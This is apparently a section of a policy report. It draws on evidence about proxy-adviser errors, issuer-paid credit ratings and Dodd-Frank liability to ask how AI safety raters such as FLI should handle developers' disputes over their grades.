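Business groups want companies to see proxy advisers' reports early. The Society for Corporate Governance (2020) asked the SEC to let companies point out factual mistakes in time for the adviser to fix them before shareholders vote. The Council of Institutional Investors (2019), which mainly represents pension funds and other large investors, says such mistakes are too rare to justify new rules.

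Both sides rely on filings in which companies publicly objected to an adviser's work. The American Council for Capital Formation, a pro-business think tank, reviewed 107 such filings made between 2016 and September 2018. Its *New Report Highlights Impact & Extent of Flawed Proxy Advisor Recommendations* counted 139 "significant errors". Companies alleged factual errors in 39 filings and analytical errors in 51, and raised other serious disputes in 49.

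CII checked the factual claims, which by its count concerned 44 reports, and found that no more than 17 of the claims had merit. In eight other cases, the adviser seemed to have relied on a mistake or a confusing passage in the company's own filings. ISS and Glass Lewis issued 31,830 reports on American companies in that period, so CII's figure amounts to roughly one confirmed error per 1,800 reports.

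CII isn't neutral, because it buys research from ISS and both advisers pay it membership fees. It also corrected its letter a day after sending it, and the corrected version still gives the number of valid claims as 17 in one place and 18 in another.

Two of the complaints show how broadly the word "error" is used. Kirby Corporation objected when ISS said one of its directors wasn't independent. He had run a company that Kirby bought four years earlier, and ISS's published policy requires a five-year gap. ACCF called this an analytical error, but ISS had applied its own rule correctly, so a fact-check would have changed nothing. Braemar, a hotel company, had a better complaint. ISS corrected its report and changed its recommendation after Braemar published more detail about why two directors had resigned. Braemar said ISS had never given it a chance to review the report.

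Nelson (2020) notes that the SEC made its own count from 260 filings over three years when it proposed new rules in 2019. The Council of Institutional Investors tried to reproduce the SEC's figures for 2018 and couldn't.

| Objection in companies' 2018 filings | SEC's count | CII's count |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 17 | 7 |
| Analytical error | 28 | 13 |
| General or policy dispute | 58 | 50 |

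CII thought most of the seven factual claims were themselves wrong. The SEC hadn't published the data linking its totals to particular filings, so outsiders couldn't check its judgments. But by either count, companies disagreed with the adviser's policies far more often than they disputed its facts.

These figures surely miss many errors, because most companies never file an objection. According to ACCF (2023), filing one exposes a company to extra liability and can damage its relationship with the adviser. HR Policy Association's *Proxy Advisory Error Rates Show Little Improvement* also lists limited time and resources as reasons not to file. In a 2018 survey that CII quotes, 66% of the investor-relations professionals who responded had noticed factual errors or misunderstandings in advisers' reports since 2014. That share includes anyone who noticed even one misunderstanding in those four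 years. A neutral check of a random sample of reports would give a much better estimate of how common errors are than the filings or the surveys.

The filings are also one-sided. CII found 67 filings from 2018 on matters in which the chief executive had a personal interest, such as pay, and the company took the executive's side in every one. A rater that checks its facts only with the company can expect the same bias.

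### How often a complaint works

Proxy advisers seldom seem to change a recommendation when a company disputes it. *Firm Responses to Proxy Advisor Recommendations* (Ertimur, Kim and Pawliczek, 2025) examines 3,575 cases between 2011 and 2022 in which ISS, Glass Lewis or both advised shareholders to vote against a company's executive pay. The company published a rebuttal in 397 cases, about 11%. An adviser then switched to supporting the company in 32 of those, or 8%.

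Rebuttals were more likely to succeed when they addressed how the company had disclosed pay or the terms of an employment agreement, and less likely when they disputed how the company had performed or which companies the adviser had compared it with. Advisers therefore seem to have been more willing to reconsider specific terms than broad judgments. In 18% of the rebuttals, the company discussed plans to change future pay, so an adviser who reversed a recommendation might sometimes have been responding to a concession rather than correcting a mistake.

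The result was similar in the 2023 Transparency Index, where companies gained about one point for every seven scores they contested. Both results are evidence against the fear that raters will give in to any company that complains. But neither study had an independent check on which complaints deserved to succeed, or a way to detect raters softening their wording before anyone complained.

### What changes when the company pays

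The evidence for leniency is much stronger when the company pays the rater. Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap as a natural experiment and compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978.

Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's before S&P switched, but S&P's then rose until the two no longer differed. Both agencies were rating the same bonds, so a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

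The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. It cut the issuer's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. Jiang and colleagues' summary doesn't report whether the higher ratings predicted defaults less well, so S&P may have been too harsh before it switched. But if S&P had only been correcting for that, its ratings should have risen for the low-fee bonds as well.

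Payment and negotiation are harder to separate in the market for CDOs, where banks paid the agencies and also discussed the design of each deal with them. A bank divides a CDO into slices called tranches, and investors in the triple-A tranche get paid first. A bigger triple-A tranche usually makes the deal more profitable for the bank. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the triple-A tranches of 916 CDOs with the sizes supported by a top agency's own model and found that the agency often allowed larger ones.

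An earlier version of Griffin and Tang's paper found that deals had, on average, 12.1% more triple-A notes than the model supported, or about $560 million where the model supported $500 million. The deals that looked worst under the model got the largest adjustments, and deals with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. If analysts had good reasons to override the model, larger adjustments should not have been followed by worse results.

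Competition between agencies made this worse. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies adjusted their CDO ratings upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Triple-A tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, so a second rating did not guarantee quality.

A rater can also depend on a company for other income. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* says that in 2015 Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings and $1.2 billion from other services. Nasdaq told the SEC that when one company complained about an adviser's facts, the adviser responded partly by trying to sell the company advice. Nasdaq didn't name the company in its letter but offered to give SEC staff more details.

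Charging the readers instead can also create bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that people acting as raters favoured ratings that suited their client's investments. They did so less when the company's own investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating.

FLI and SaferAI publish their grades for free, so the studies of issuer fees are weak evidence of how they would behave if they let companies see drafts. Their donors are more like the investors in the 2018 study. A foundation that worries about AI may prefer harsh grades, even if it never asks for them. The evidence on fees applies much better to the auditors that Illinois will require developers to hire from 2028. Illinois bans pay that depends on the result, but a developer that dislikes an audit can still hire a different auditor the next year. An evaluator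 that charges nothing may also go easy on a developer if it needs early access to that developer's models.

FLI could test the effect of a hearing by sending companies a random half of each edition's 333 entries before publication. Outside checkers who didn't know which half the companies had seen would then look for errors both for and against the companies. If hearings improve accuracy, the half that companies saw should have fewer errors. If hearings also make ratings more lenient, most of the errors left in that half should favour the companies. One edition might contain too few errors to give a clear answer, but several raters could combine their results.

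### Credit ratings after Dodd-Frank

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) is the best-known test of whether liability makes raters careful or timid. Supporters of the Act expected the threat of lawsuits to make agencies investigate properly. The rival prediction was that agencies would protect themselves by rating too low, since investors may sue when a top-rated bond defaults, but people rarely sue when a poorly rated bond pays out as promised.

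Dimitrov and colleagues compared 18,606 rating announcements made between January 2006 and the Act's passage in July 2010 with 8,019 made from then until May 2012. All the announcements were about bonds from American companies outside finance. The researchers counted a rating below investment grade, or "junk", as a false warning if the bond didn't default within a year.

| | Before the Act | After the Act |
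|---|---|---|
| Average rating, on S&P's scale | BB+ | BBB- (one step higher) |
| Announcements that were false warnings | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Average change in bond price around a downgrade | -1.02% | -0.65% |
| Average change in share price around a downgrade, relative to the market | -2.46% | -1.25% |

The higher ratings and less frequent false warnings in the first two rows came as the economy was recovering and companies' finances were improving. After adjusting for the companies' finances and other characteristics, the study found that the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act. A bond that previously had a 40% chance of being rated junk would now have a chance of about 44%. The odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high, which raised the probability by about 14 percentage points for an average bond.

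Downgrades also moved prices less, as they would if investors thought agencies were downgrading companies to protect themselves. The market's response to upgrades didn't change. The effects were largest in industries where Fitch, the third big agency, had the smallest share of the business. Moody's and S&P had the most future income to lose in those industries, so they had more reason to protect their reputations.

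The study counts a junk rating as a false warning if the bond doesn't default within a year. That is a severe test, because most junk bonds don't default in any given year, and a junk rating can be a sensible warning even if the bond survives. The results held when Dimitrov and colleagues allowed two years for a default. But none of the investment-grade bonds they studied defaulted within a year, so the Act could not have reduced missed warnings of that kind, and the study could detect the harm from extra caution far more easily than the benefit.

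It also couldn't compare agencies covered by the Act with similar ones that weren't. The Act increased the agencies' liability and the SEC's power over them at the same time, soon after the financial crisis had badly damaged their reputations. Any of these changes could have affected ratings.

### Later studies disagree

deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, challenges the claim that the ratings got worse. He measured how well corporate ratings ranked companies by risk, how often they were wrong, how stable they were and how early they warned of defaults. Compared with the years before July 2007, the ratings from July 2009 to 2013 were as good or better on nearly every test.

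deHaan agrees that markets relied on the ratings less, but he blames the agencies' damaged reputations. After the crisis, lenders' interest rates depended less on a borrower's credit rating, and fewer loan contracts tied the interest rate to it. The decline was smaller for Fitch, which had attracted less of the blame for the crisis, and lenders began to use ratings again towards the end of the period. Dodd-Frank was still in force then, so the recovery fits damaged reputations better than a lasting effect of the Act. His later period starts a year before the Act passed, though, which makes his study a less direct test of the law.

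Two later studies find that the Act made agencies more careful. *An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act on determinants* (Ahmed, Wang and Xu, 2024) found that ratings followed companies' financial figures more closely after the Act and predicted defaults better, at least partly for that reason. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022) found that agencies waited for more quarters of good financial results before upgrading a company. They then had to reverse fewer upgrades, and fewer of the upgraded companies defaulted. The Act had little effect on their decisions to downgrade.

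Other results are mixed:

- S&P's ratings were lower than those of Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, after the Act, according to the Mike Ilitch School of Business' *Francesca Toscano's article accepted for publication in corporate finance journal*.
- Fitch's ratings had less effect on companies' borrowing costs, according to *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on the Informational Content*, which supports Dimitrov and colleagues.
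- S&P's ratings of American state governments became higher and more stable, according to *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018), which is the opposite of what a timid rater would do.

Agencies probably became stricter with companies after 2010, but the claim that their ratings became less accurate looks weaker than it did in 2015. The finding about upgrades helps explain how both sides could be partly right. Agencies demanded more evidence for the kind of rating most likely to get them sued, and those ratings improved.

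AI raters would probably err in the opposite direction and grade too generously, because developers are more likely than readers to sue them. Readers would learn to discount good grades for the same reason that investors discounted downgrades after 2010. Bad grades would be more informative, because the rater had taken a legal risk to publish them.

How a rater responds to a legal threat also depends on how much money it has. Moody's can hire more analysts, but the Midas Project can't afford to. A nonprofit may instead stop grading, as Leapfrog did for hospitals that ignored its survey, and studies of published ratings could easily miss that.

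Researchers can't copy the Dodd-Frank studies for AI because AI ratings have no equivalent of a default, and nine companies graded twice a year would provide too few cases. They could instead compare raters' drafts before and after lawyers read them. Legal risk is making a rater careful if the lawyers mostly remove claims that the evidence doesn't support, and timid if they mostly remove claims that it does. Raters would have to share privileged documents for this, so a researcher would probably need to promise confidentiality.

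### Does OpenAI need a borrower's protections?

Nobody seriously proposes giving OpenAI every right that a borrower has under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but people disagree over how many of those rights a large company needs. Some would give it fewer because it has money, access to the press and control of the evidence. Those who would give it more reply that a false statement is false however rich the company is, and that it harms readers too.

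The best argument for giving a developer less is that it usually holds the evidence in a dispute over an AI rating. The Act puts the burden of proving a debt on the lender or debt collector because they should have the records. The same reasoning puts the burden of proof on OpenAI in a rating dispute.

Evidence from disputes with proxy advisers weakens the argument from publicity. Companies' rebuttals to these advisers are often long and detailed, and larger companies are more likely to publish them. But Ertimur and colleagues found that when the adviser didn't change its recommendation, companies that published a rebuttal did no better in the vote than those that didn't. Where both advisers opposed the pay plan, companies that published one did about 5% worse. When the adviser did change its recommendation, support was about 25% higher.

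Companies may have published rebuttals because they already knew the vote was going badly, and some investors had probably voted before they could read one. Even so, the result suggests that a company's own statement is a poor substitute for a correction by the rater. Axios reported Mistral's objections, for example, but the company's grade was still an F.

Richer companies are better able to use whatever process exists. Before 2021, ISS generally sent draft reports for fact-checking to companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest American firms. Smaller companies generally did not get drafts, although they had fewer staff to deal with a mistake after publication. An AI rater that informally consults its contacts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind could easily end up giving large developers the same advantage.

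Raters may also be more likely to make errors about smaller and foreign developers. A company may publish a policy only in Chinese or French, or have no employee whose job is to answer surveys. FLI's evidence on DeepSeek referred to three generations of the company's models. One example doesn't prove a pattern, but a rater could check for one by comparing how many of each company's entries it later had to correct.

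The harm from an error also depends on how close a company is to a grade that others won't accept. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (2022) found that after the Act, companies with low credit ratings cut their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies, apparently to avoid another costly downgrade. A bank that already had doubts about Mistral might drop it over an F, while few people would stop using Gemini because Google DeepMind got a C- instead of a C.

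A grade that is too generous may go uncorrected. A developer won't usually dispute an undeserved B, and the people who might be harmed by trusting it may never see the evidence against it.

### Who acts on a grade

How much process a company needs depends heavily on what happens to it after a bad grade. For proxy advice, earlier studies that Ertimur and colleagues cite found that a negative recommendation from ISS shifts shareholder votes by 20% to 25% on average, and one from Glass Lewis by about 13%. In an ACCF survey, companies reported that an average of 19.3% of all votes followed ISS's negative recommendation within three business days in 2017, so a correction that arrives a week later may be too late to affect those votes.

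It's much less clear who acts on AI safety grades. Journalists report them and raters borrow from one another, but that doesn't show that an investor, insurer, business customer or government has treated a developer differently because of a grade. Illinois's new law requires audits but doesn't set a minimum grade from FLI or anyone else. If grades mostly cause embarrassment, a large developer may need only a quick correction.

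That would change if someone attached a rule to a grade, as CalPERS did with credit ratings. Suppose a government agency bought AI services only from companies with at least a C in FLI's index. Google DeepMind only just got a C, so a small mistake in one domain would disqualify it. If the agency chose a supplier before FLI corrected the mistake, the company's wealth wouldn't help much, and the agency's staff would lose a product that met their own standard.

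The most direct way to find out whether grades have this kind of power is to look for them in government purchasing rules, insurers' application forms and funds' investment policies. Grades could also influence decisions without appearing in any written rule. To measure that, researchers could show purchasing managers descriptions of two similar AI suppliers and randomly vary the safety grades. Developers would have a weak claim to protections like a borrower's if raising a supplier's grade from D to C rarely changed a manager's choice, and a stronger claim if it often did, especially if the developer was a small supplier that depended on a few contracts.
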